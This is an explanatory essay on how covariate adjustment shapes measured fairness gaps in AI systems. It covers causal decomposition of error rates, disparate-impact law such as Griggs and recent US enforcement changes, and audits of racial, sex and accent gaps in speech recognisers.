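In their diagrams, Pfohl and colleagues link group membership to the other variables through unobserved common causes and do not treat it as a cause itself. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, treat group membership as a cause and divide a gap in false positive or false negative rates into three parts. They illustrate these parts with defendants who did not reoffend.

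- The direct part is the change in a white defendant's chance of a high-risk label if the model treated him as Black but his prior convictions and age stayed the same.
- The indirect part is the change if the model still treated him as white but he had the prior convictions he would have had as a Black man.
- The spurious part is the difference that would remain between the groups if all the defendants had been white. It comes from characteristics such as age that differ between the groups but that race does not cause.

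Suppose a model's chance of wrongly labelling someone high-risk is 10%, plus 3 percentage points if they belong to group B, 5 for each prior conviction and 10 if they are under 25. Among people who do not reoffend, members of B have two prior convictions on average and members of A have one, and the difference is entirely due to police watching B more closely. Of these people, 40% in B and 20% in A are under 25. The false positive rate is therefore 27% for B and 17% for A.

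| Part of the gap | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 points for being in B | 3 |
| Indirect | 1 extra conviction × 5 points | 5 |
| Spurious | 0.2 more under 25 × 10 points | 2 |
| Total | 27% − 17% | 10 |

An auditor who adjusts for age gets a gap of 8 points, which is the effect of group membership through both causal routes. Adjusting for prior convictions as well leaves a gap of 3 points, which is the direct effect. The raw gap and the two adjusted gaps are all correct, but the auditor needs to know the causal diagram to tell what each one measures.

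In this example the parts simply add up. To cover models in which they interact, Zhang and Bareinboim measure two of them in the opposite direction and subtract:

gap = direct part, from A to B − indirect part, from B to A − spurious part, from B to A

The error rates alone do not determine how much of a gap is direct, indirect or spurious. In an extreme example, race, prior convictions and age always have the same value. One model uses only race, another only prior convictions and a third only age. All three have a gap of 100 points, but the gap is entirely direct in the first model, indirect in the second and spurious in the third.

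Reducing the total gap can make direct discrimination worse. On simulated data, Zhang and Bareinboim trained an ordinary model whose false positive rate was 47.6 points lower for one group, even though the direct part of the gap added 38.1 points to that group's rate. When they constrained the model to halve the gap, it fell to 23.8 points, but the direct part grew to 62.0. The other parts hardly changed in total, so the model had reduced the gap by penalising membership of that group more heavily. They then trained a model with all three parts halved. It had the same total gap and almost the same accuracy, but a direct part of only 19.1 points.

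Estimating the parts from real data is harder than defining them. If race, age and prior convictions all affect reoffending, then reoffending is a collider, and race and age may be associated among people who did not reoffend even if they are unrelated among defendants in general. Under Zhang and Bareinboim's diagram for COMPAS, their method cannot estimate the parts for any model that uses prior convictions, so they had to drop that feature to train a model with almost no direct effect of race. That model was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for an unrestricted model with all the features.

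When the data do not determine an effect, researchers can calculate a range for it, as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for a recidivism score. But the range still depends on a causal diagram, and people can disagree about how to draw it. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a characteristic that race does not cause. Someone who thinks racial segregation affects where people live would call postcode a mediator, which would move part of the gap from spurious to indirect.

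### Can race or sex be a cause?

The indirect part depends on how many prior convictions a white man would have had if he had been Black. Holland's resolution of Lord's paradox relied on imagining a different diet, but he did not think we could imagine a different race in the same way. He wrote that "an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann, 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*). An experimenter can give the same student either of two diets, but in Holland's view, changing a person's race would make them a different person, so there is no single individual whose two outcomes we could compare.

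Holland's *Causation and Race* (2003) still gives race an important role, because an intervention may affect some groups more than others. An auditor who followed Holland could ask whether a noise filter helps B's speakers as much as A's, but would not ask how race affects a recogniser's errors.

In 2014 the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed a way to interpret adjusted racial gaps without imagining a change of race. The adjusted gap can represent the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some other characteristic, such as childhood poverty. The imagined intervention then acts on poverty, which governments can change. On this reading, the recogniser's adjusted gap is a prediction that the error rate for B's speakers would fall from 15.2% to 6.8% if they had A's mix of clean and noisy recordings.

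That prediction also rests on the causal assumption that noise itself makes the noisy recordings harder. If B's noisy recordings also come from cheaper phones, quieter rooms alone will not bring the error rate down to 6.8%. Lord had the same doubt about the fertilised crops in his example.

Other researchers still treat race as a cause but define it more narrowly. An experimenter can't change a patient's race but can change what a doctor believes it is. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* gives the example of randomly assigning a race to fictitious patients and comparing clinicians' diagnoses. This works even better for a model that takes race as an input, because an auditor can change that input and rerun the model on an otherwise identical case. The direct part of Zhang and Bareinboim's split is therefore much easier to make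 sense of than the indirect part, which requires imagining the person with a different life history.

Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, thinks this whole approach misunderstands race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. The sketch, like an experiment with fictitious job applicants, changes the signs by which people recognise race. She argues that race is a social category formed by slavery, segregation and other practices, not just these signs. It affects what a person's other characteristics mean, so two people cannot be identical in every relevant respect except race. She also argues that calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it, so identifying discrimination requires a moral theory of fair treatment as well as an account of the social category.

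Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this criticism to causal diagrams. The usual diagram of the Berkeley admissions has an arrow from sex to department, which makes department a mediator. But if expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what makes sex a social category, that arrow is a mistake, because it represents part of what sex is as an effect of sex. Holding department fixed while changing sex would also assume that applying to study engineering means the same thing for a woman as for a man.

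One reply is that the law already relies on the comparison they reject. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites a 2020 decision in which the US Supreme Court asked whether the outcome would have been different if a person's sex had been different. The paper accepts that this idea is hard to state precisely. Some philosophers go further and argue that we cannot explain racial discrimination at all unless race is a cause. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* defends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, and separates that question from whether scientific methods give us good reason to believe it is.

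The dispute affects some adjustments more than others. Hardly anyone would say that recording in a noisy kitchen is part of belonging to group B, so an auditor can estimate the effect of quieter recordings without settling what race is. That question is harder to avoid when adjusting for dialect. A company might compare its recogniser's errors on Black and white speakers who share a dialect and find no gap. If race only influences dialect, the company has shown that race has no effect by other routes, but if speaking the dialect is part of what being Black means in that society, the company has removed some of the difference it set out to study.

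## Which covariates is it legitimate to adjust for?

Two auditors can agree on a causal diagram and still disagree about which gap to report. In the earlier example of defendants wrongly labelled high-risk, the gap was 8 points after adjusting for age and 3 after adjusting for prior convictions as well. Suppose both accept that convictions are a mediator, because police watch members of group B more closely. One auditor thinks a court may hold a conviction against a defendant regardless of how the police caught him, and reports 3 points. The other thinks the model passes on the unfairness of the policing, and reports 8.

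The auditors have to decide whether a difference that passes through convictions counts as unfair, and more data about defendants would not settle that question. Their answer may depend on whose conduct they are judging, since the developer chose to use convictions as an input but did not choose where police patrol.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

In 1955 the Duke Power Company, an American electricity supplier, began to require a high-school diploma for promotion. Far fewer of its Black employees than its white employees had one. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that this requirement, and an intelligence test the company also used, violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that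 the Act also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Lawyers call this disparate impact, and they call intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

Jung and colleagues quote a warning that the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres drew from the case. An analyst who regressed hiring on race would probably find a smaller racial gap after adjusting for diplomas. The smaller gap would not be a defence, because the employees were challenging the diploma requirement itself. Ayres called this included-variable bias, the distortion from adjusting for a covariate that carries the disparity one is trying to measure. The better-known omitted-variable bias comes from leaving out a relevant covariate, such as payment history that a lender considers but an analyst cannot see.

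Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, reduce Griggs to a small model. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and half of all employees have a diploma. The correlation between being Black and having a diploma is ρ, which is negative if fewer Black employees have one. Experience, E, runs from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving, and is unrelated to race or diplomas. If H is 1 for employees with a diploma and 0 for the rest, then

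chance of promotion = E × H

This formula does not include race, so the gap is zero between Black and white employees with the same experience and diploma status.

To find the gap with only experience held fixed, we need the share of each group with a diploma, which is (1 + ρ)/2 for Black employees and (1 − ρ)/2 for white employees. Therefore

gap at experience E = E × (1 + ρ)/2 − E × (1 − ρ)/2 = E × ρ

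The average value of E is 1/2, so the average gap is ρ/2. The table gives the result for ρ = −0.4.

| | Black employees | White employees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a diploma | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Promoted, among those with a diploma | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Promoted, among those without | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Promoted, overall | 15% | 35% | −20 points |

A regression that includes diplomas, experience and their product describes the company's promotions perfectly, so it would pass the usual checks. Its coefficient for race approaches zero as the data grow, which correctly indicates that the company treats Black and white employees with the same experience and education alike. The regression is a sensible first test for disparate treatment, but it can't detect the disparate impact of the diploma rule.

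Jung and colleagues stipulate that experience is a legitimate reason for promotion. If a company had refused to hire Black workers until recently, the objection to the diploma would also apply to experience.

Included-variable bias can also hide a gap in error rates. Suppose a hiring model accepts everyone with a diploma and rejects everyone without one, but diplomas have no bearing on performance. If 30% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants have a diploma, the model wrongly rejects 70% of the Black applicants who would do the job well and 30% of the white ones. An auditor who adjusts for diplomas finds no gap, because the model rejects every good applicant without a diploma and none of those with one, whatever their race.

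Adjustment is most dangerous when an auditor adjusts for every input of a model that does not use race as an input. The adjusted racial gap in decisions is then zero by construction, no matter how arbitrary the inputs are.

### Adjusting for risk alone

Most real covariates are more useful than the diploma in this example. A postcode may stand in for race and also help predict whether a borrower will repay. Ayres suggested keeping such a covariate in the regression but capping its coefficient at a level the analyst could justify. Jung and colleagues think such a cap would be hard to determine and defend, and propose a method they call risk-adjusted regression.

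The analyst first uses all the available information, including race and sex, to estimate each person's risk, meaning the chance of the outcome that would justify the decision. For a loan this is the chance of default, and for a police frisk it is the chance that the person has a weapon. The analyst then regresses the decision on group and estimated risk, and nothing else:

log-odds of the decision = group term + function of risk

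The last step is a sensitivity analysis for hidden factors.

A test for discrimination can legitimately use sex to estimate risk, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. An estimate that ignored sex would exaggerate women's risk and distort the comparison.

Suppose police frisk 60% of the people they stop who are wearing hooded tops and 20% of the others. In group B, 70% of the people they stop wear hooded tops, compared with 30% in group A. The police therefore frisk 48% of B and 32% of A. Adjusting for clothing removes this gap. If everyone is equally likely to be armed, whatever they wear, adjusting for risk leaves the full 16-point gap. If people in hooded tops are three times as likely to be armed, and nothing else affects risk, adjusting for risk removes the gap.

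Adjusting for risk can also be too lenient. Suppose a hooded top raised the chance of carrying a weapon only from 2.0% to 2.1%, and nothing else affected risk. Each level of risk would then correspond to one kind of clothing, so the adjustment would remove the whole gap, even though the police were tripling their frisk rate in response to a trivial difference. In real data, many things affect risk, so the analyst can often compare people with and without hooded tops who have about the same risk.

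Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. They estimated each pedestrian's risk of carrying a weapon partly from the behaviour officers recorded. Adjusting for this estimated risk showed a substantially larger excess in frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians than a regression that adjusted for every recorded covariate. The excess persisted when they allowed search policies to differ by location. One likely reason for the larger gap is that officers relied on some signs more than their value for finding weapons justified, and those signs were more common among Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

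These gaps are in how often officers frisked people, not in how often a model was wrong, and the method does not transfer easily to errors. An auditor could try to estimate each recording's difficulty from all its features, then compare a speech recogniser's errors on equally difficult recordings. But a recording's difficulty depends partly on the recogniser, whereas whether a pedestrian has a weapon does not depend on the police. A dialect may be difficult for the recogniser only because the developer trained it on too few speakers of that dialect. The auditor would need a separate measure of difficulty, such as how often human transcribers disagree, but transcribers may also be worse at dialects they seldom hear.

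### The case against error rates

Jung and colleagues object to using error rates to measure discrimination at all. For example, comparing how often a bank turns away Black and white applicants who would have repaid means grouping people by a later outcome, which the bank could not know when it decided. Because of infra-marginality, the rates can also differ even when the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. Jung and colleagues therefore think error rates are a poor match for what lawyers and policymakers usually mean by discrimination.

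Their objection has force for loans, bail and frisks, where someone decides under uncertainty and a person's risk may justify the decision. It has much less force for speech recognition. The speaker has already said the words, a wrong transcript is itself the harm, and a high risk of being misheard doesn't justify the error.

Even for loans, comparing people with equal estimated risk can miss a serious problem, because the estimate depends on what the bank knows. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay. The bank's records split group A into one half with a 90% chance of repaying and another with a 10% chance. Its records on group B are so poor that it estimates a 50% chance for everyone in B. The bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance is above 60%.

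| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 45 | 0 |
| Would repay but are refused | 5 (10%) | 50 (100%) |

The bank applies the same threshold to both groups, and its estimates are accurate given its records, but it turns away every creditworthy applicant in B. The error rates show which applicants are harmed by what the bank doesn't know, and better records could reduce that harm. They do not show that the bank applied a double standard, so an auditor who wants to judge both its decisions and its information needs both comparisons.

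### Allowable covariates in health research

Health researchers have had to decide which differences in medical care are unfair. The US Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment* did not count a racial difference in the quality of care as a disparity if it came from patients' clinical needs, their preferences or the appropriateness of the treatment. The committee also excluded differences that came from access-related factors, such as insurance, because Congress had asked it about differences that access could not account for.

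Not all researchers kept that last exclusion. When Thomas McGuire and other health economists turned the definition into a statistical method in 2006, they adjusted for patients' health but counted differences due to income and insurance as part of the disparity. So two studies that cite the same definition may treat insurance in opposite ways.

In 2021 the epidemiologist John Jackson described the choice in general terms. A covariate is allowable if the analyst judges that differences due to it are not unfair. The analyst directly standardises the groups to a common mix of the allowable covariates, and everything else keeps its actual distribution within each group.

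Suppose a model that looks for fractures in X-rays has a base miss rate of 5%, which rises by 10 percentage points if the patient is over 80 and by 10 points if the hospital uses an old machine. In group B, 40% of patients are over 80 and 60% are X-rayed on old machines. In group A, both figures are 20%. Age and machine are unrelated within each group.

| Covariates the auditor treats as allowable | B's miss rate | A's miss rate | Disparity |
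|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Age | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Age and machine | 12% | 12% | 0 |

The averages are taken over a population with equal numbers from both groups. An auditor might treat age as allowable because group B is older through no one's wrongdoing, but not treat the machine as allowable because B's hospitals have old equipment that they can't afford to replace. She would then report a disparity of 4 points. The developer might reply that it does not buy the hospitals' equipment, and report zero as its own share of the disparity.

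A covariate that is not allowable may still be necessary for another part of the analysis. Suppose the auditor wants to know how much new machines would reduce the disparity. Hospitals with new machines may also have more skilled radiographers, so she has to adjust for staff skill to avoid attributing its effect to the machines. But she should not compare groups A and B at equal levels of staff skill, since that would remove part of the disparity she wants to measure. Jackson's method uses staff skill to estimate the effect of the machines, then averages over each group's actual distribution of staff skill.

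Jackson also lets the analyst choose different allowable covariates for the imagined intervention than for measuring the disparity. For instance, hospitals might give patients with equally urgent injuries the same access to new machines regardless of group, while the auditor still adjusts the disparity only for age.

None of this determines which covariates it is legitimate to adjust for. Even clinical need, the least controversial candidate, can result from earlier unfairness. For example, some patients have larger tumours because they lacked insurance. A doctor has to treat the tumour a patient has, so she can legitimately base her decisions on its size. But a health ministry that adjusted for tumour size when comparing deaths between the groups would leave out the harm done by late diagnosis.

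### Job-relatedness in American courts

American courts decide disparate-impact cases in three steps, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The plaintiff must first show that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group, usually by comparing selection rates. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

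In the simplified version of Griggs, the plaintiff could begin with promotion rates of 15% and 35%, without adjusting for diplomas. The company would then have to justify its diploma rule with evidence about the job. Adjusting for diplomas at the start would mean assuming the rule was justified before the company had provided that evidence.

In their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, federal agencies offered a rule of thumb for the first step. They would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, the ratio is 74%, which is below the 80% threshold. Software developers often treat this rule as the legal definition of discrimination, but Raghavan and Kim point out that it has never been a rule of law. It also ignores sample size. A firm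 that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has the same ratio as one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, but at the second firm, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would give women the higher rate.

Even a comparison of selection rates requires choosing whom to compare. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that most cannery workers were non-white and most employees in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison because many of the cannery workers might not have been qualified for the other jobs. Jung and colleagues note that deciding who counts as qualified is much like deciding what to adjust for in a regression.

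### European courts and New York's audits

In European Union law, the counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The German department store Bilka excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme, and most of its part-time workers were women. Comparing part-time women with part-time men would have shown no gap, just as adjusting for diplomas would have shown none in Griggs. In 1986, the European Court of Justice required the store to show that excluding part-time workers met a real business need and was necessary to meet it.

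Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that European courts have no settled rule for which groups to compare, which statistics to use or how large a disparity must be. Judges decide these questions case by case, so the researchers set no threshold for conditional demographic disparity. Judges can therefore consider covariates that matter in one workplace but not in another, but a developer can't know in advance which adjusted gap a court will find relevant.

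New York City gives auditors much less discretion. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, with groups defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The required ratios do not adjust for qualifications or measure errors, and the law sets no pass mark.

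The unadjusted ratio for a rule like Duke Power's would be 15 ÷ 35 = 0.43, low enough to expose the rule. But the ratio would be just as low if the whole difference came from experience the job really required. An unadjusted ratio can also make a company look worse for recruiting more widely. Suppose a tool selects half the men who apply and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. The company then advertises to women with less experience, another 100 apply, and the tool selects 10 of them. It now selects more women, 50 of 200, but the ratio falls to 0.5.

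### American enforcement in late 2026

The US government has largely abandoned disparate-impact enforcement, although Title VII still prohibits disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to a letter from Congressman Scott, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced in September 2025 that it would end its disparate-impact investigations.

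The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), adopted on 4 June, commits the agency not to "commence, develop, or continue to pursue" disparate-impact litigation. The agency says it is concentrating on disparate treatment because its resources are limited and because it considers intentional discrimination inherently more serious than unintended disparities.

Five days later the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the lawyers who advise the executive branch. They concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because the threat of liability for unequal results alone pressures employers to make decisions by race. They cite New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*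 (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

The Office of Legal Counsel would make disparate-impact cases much harder to win. It presumes that workplace requirements are job-related, so an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. The Justice Department lists aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices that employers could use without being liable merely because groups' results differ.

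For an auditor, the main change is who has to show that a covariate is legitimate. Under the usual reading of Griggs, Duke Power had to show that diplomas were related to performance. Under the government's new reading, a court would presume that they were, and the employees would have to rebut this. The gap adjusted for diplomas, which is zero, would then be closer to the legally relevant gap.

Former agency leaders dispute this reading. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the government relies heavily on Justice Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and ignores how the majority reconciled the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. Congress also wrote the job-relatedness and business-necessity requirement into Title VII in 1991. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) explains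 that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend that statute or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. A rejected applicant can therefore still sue over a hiring model, but without the EEOC's help in court.

The *Uniform Guidelines* are also being withdrawn. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed them from its hiring regulations but kept its own requirement that employment practices be job-related. The EEOC plans to rescind them too, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent its proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government projects a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027.

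Employers still have reasons to measure gaps. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, warns that statistics that once supported a disparate-impact claim may now be used as evidence of intentional discrimination. The two claims call for different adjustments. To test whether a hiring tool treats equally placed applicants differently by race, an employer has reason to adjust for every legitimate input the tool uses. An employer preparing for a private disparate-impact claim should start with the unadjusted selection rates and then check whether each input is related to the job.

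## What happened to measured gaps after adjustment?

The effect of covariate adjustment on measured gaps has varied. In speech recognition, several gaps between men and women shrank after adjustment, while the gap between Black and white speakers persisted. The audits also controlled for different variables, so two adjusted gaps between the same groups may not measure the same thing.

### Black and white speakers in the United States

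In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and used propensity scores to match snippets from the two groups on speaker age, speaker sex and snippet length. Matching kept 2,141 snippets from each group, a little under half of those available, spoken by 73 Black and 42 white people.

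The five systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The main text of the article gives only this matched gap, so it does not show how much matching changed the gap. Koenecke and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, using 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and about the same age had said word for word. The second row of this table is the average of the results they list for the five systems.

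| What the comparison holds fixed | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and snippet length | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Age, sex and the words themselves | 19% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |

Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap on identical phrases as "equally large". This is true of the ratio of error rates, but the gap in percentage points fell by more than a third, probably because short, common phrases are easier for a recogniser whoever says them.

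Herron and colleagues point out that the first comparison balanced age and sex separately, so one group could still have contained more young men than the other. The stricter comparison also avoids this problem, because the two people who said each phrase were alike in both age and sex.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, not with grammar or vocabulary. As further evidence, they found that text-prediction models such as GPT-2 predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. However, their comparison of matched phrases could not detect the effect of grammar that only one group uses. For example, one Black speaker said "he a pastor", leaving out the verb as speakers of African American English often do. That phrase could enter the comparison only if a white speaker had also said it.

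*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports a direct test of this feature. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the word error rate of all five recognisers. Simplifying a group of consonants, as when "test" becomes "tes", raised it by only 0.6 to 3.2 points, and reliably in only three of the five. These were freely available recognisers with error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% on the recordings, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to commercial systems. But the results suggest that grammar contributes to the 16-point gap, whereas treating the gap on identical phrases as the whole racial gap requires assuming that it does not.

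### Tape recorders and home towns

Matching could not control for where people lived, because no place had interviews with both groups. The white speakers were all interviewed in California, and the Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. Any adjustment for region would have rested entirely on assumptions.

| Place | Speakers | Median error rate | Dialect features per word |
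|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington | Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | White | 18% | not counted |
| Humboldt County | White | 15% | not counted |

Error rates rose with the number of features of African American English in people's speech, and the recognisers did almost as well in Rochester as in Sacramento. Koenecke and colleagues took this as a sign that dialect mattered more than region. They also noted that the Princeville interviewers had used cassette tape and the others digital recorders, but thought this unlikely to affect the main results.

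Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined the recordings more closely in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, had an error rate of 56% on single utterances from the Princeville interviews, about twice its rate on interviews from two places in Georgia. Li and colleagues then found a documentary, recorded with professional equipment, in which Princeville residents answer similar questions. Whisper's error rate was 29% on 316 utterances from the film.

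This is strong evidence that the recordings matter, but 27 points probably overstates the effect of tape. The film's editors may have kept people's clearest answers. Whisper's error rate was only 33% on the uncut Princeville interviews, which include the interviewer's voice, so splitting the tapes into single utterances may have caused some of the errors. Li and colleagues also trained small text-prediction models on the interviews from each place, and Princeville speech was the hardest to predict for most of them. Princeville therefore had both poor recordings and the most distinctive language, and their effects can't be separated using the interviews alone.

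Tape recording cannot explain the whole gap that Koenecke and colleagues found, because their Washington, D.C., interviews were recorded digitally in 2016 and still had a median error rate far above both Californian medians.

A later audit avoids the regional problem by taking all its speakers from the Pacific Northwest. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers across systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. Google's and Apple's systems each had a gap of 10 points, Amazon's had a gap of 2, and IBM's had none. The average gap is much smaller than 16 points, but the whole difference can't be attributed to region, because the speakers, the recordings and probably the software versions also differed.

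Reading the original 16 points as a gap between Black and white Americans in general assumes that region and equipment made little difference. Evidence since 2020 supports a gap but gives good reason to doubt the 16-point figure.

### Men and women reading aloud

LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, gives an audit thousands of recordings but few speakers. Its "clean" test set has 40 speakers, and its harder "other" test set has 33. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) used LibriSpeech to introduce mixed-effects regression to audits of speech recognisers. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) repeated the analysis with Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 language model that accepts speech.

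Both audits began with the raw ratio of men's error rate to women's. They then added a separate adjustment for each speaker, and finally a numerical summary of each sentence's content. The table shows the ratios with their 95% confidence intervals.

| System and test set | Raw | Allowing for speakers | Allowing for speakers and sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 recogniser, clean | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |
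| 2021 recogniser, other | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) | 1.19 (0.87–1.64) |
| Qwen2-Audio, clean | 0.72 (0.55–0.94) | 0.78 (0.60–1.01) | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) |
| Qwen2-Audio, other | 1.16 (1.01–1.33) | 1.13 (0.88–1.45) | 1.02 (0.81–1.29) |

In the raw ratios, both systems appear to work better for men on the clean set and for women on the other set, and all four results are statistically significant. None of the four remains significant after allowing for differences between speakers.

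Liu concludes that differences between speakers and sentences largely explain the gaps, but the table shows only that the gaps are uncertain. Accounting for speakers changed each ratio by 0.06 or less, and the results lost significance mostly because the intervals widened or the ratio was already close to the threshold. With 20 men and 20 women, a few people with unusual voices can produce a gap of this size. The final interval for Qwen2-Audio on the clean set still includes an error rate 60% higher for women than for men.

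Adjusting for sentences changed the ratios themselves more in three of the four cases, and this adjustment is well justified because LibriSpeech's speakers read from books. A man who got a difficult passage had not composed it. In an audit of conversation, the same adjustment would remove differences in what people choose to say.

Liu also took the summary of each sentence from Qwen2-Audio, reasoning that it captures what is difficult for the model. In a simulation with no real difference between men and women, adjusting for these summaries correctly reduced a false ratio of 1.12 to 1.00. But a sentence's difficulty, like a recording's, depends partly on the model, so the adjustment could also hide faults in the model's training. For audiobooks, how to interpret the adjusted gap depends on whether a passage's difficulty is an accident of how the test was put together.

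### Voice commands

Fair-Speech has many more speakers. To build it, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, 2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record themselves giving commands to a voice assistant in their own words. A large version of Whisper had the following raw error rates.

| Comparison | Higher error rate | Lower error rate |
|---|---|---|
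| Sex | Men, 7.9% | Women, 3.9% |
| Ethnicity | Black, 9.5% | White, 4.0% |
| First language | English, 6.1% | Another language, 3.8% |
| Age | 31 to 45, 7.5% | 46 to 65, 3.7% |

Some of these gaps are odd, because recognisers usually do worse with people who learned English later in life, and voices change little in middle age. Herron and colleagues suspected that the groups were unbalanced. For example, most of the recordings from Black speakers came from men, so the gap between men and women could partly reflect the gap between Black speakers and everyone else.

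One study tested three speech recognisers, including a smaller version of Whisper, after removing the noisiest recordings and the speakers with extreme error rates. It then compared only groups that were alike in every recorded trait except one. The overall differences by age and sex disappeared, although women had much higher error rates than men in some combinations of traits and much lower rates in others. Black speakers still had higher error rates than average, and white speakers had lower ones.

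Among native English speakers, Black speakers had higher error rates than every other ethnic group in all three systems. This raised the average error rate for native speakers as a whole, which explains the puzzling result for first language.

The finding that the Black–white gap persisted is better supported than the finding that the others disappeared. Fair-Speech divides people by two sexes, four age bands, seven ethnic groups, three income bands and whether English is their first language, which makes 336 combinations with fewer than two speakers in each on average. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 35 speakers per group. Merging some of the rarer categories helped, but they could still easily have missed a real difference between men and women. They then treated age, sex and income as unimportant and stopped holding them fixed, so their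 later results depend on those differences being absent.

Veliche and colleagues had already run a mixed-effects regression on one of their own recognisers. Men's error rate was 1.5 times women's in the raw figures and 1.4 times in the regression. Black speakers' error rate was twice white speakers' in the regression, but the raw ratio was only 1.2 for the recogniser the researchers say they analysed, and 2.3 for another in the same article. They may have named the wrong recogniser, or a few speakers with very high error rates may have distorted the raw figures. Until we know which explanation is right, the rise from 1.2 to 2 is not good evidence that adjustment widened the gap.

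### Accents in newer systems

Newer speech recognisers have lower error rates, but the gaps between accents have not reliably closed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the best system for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.

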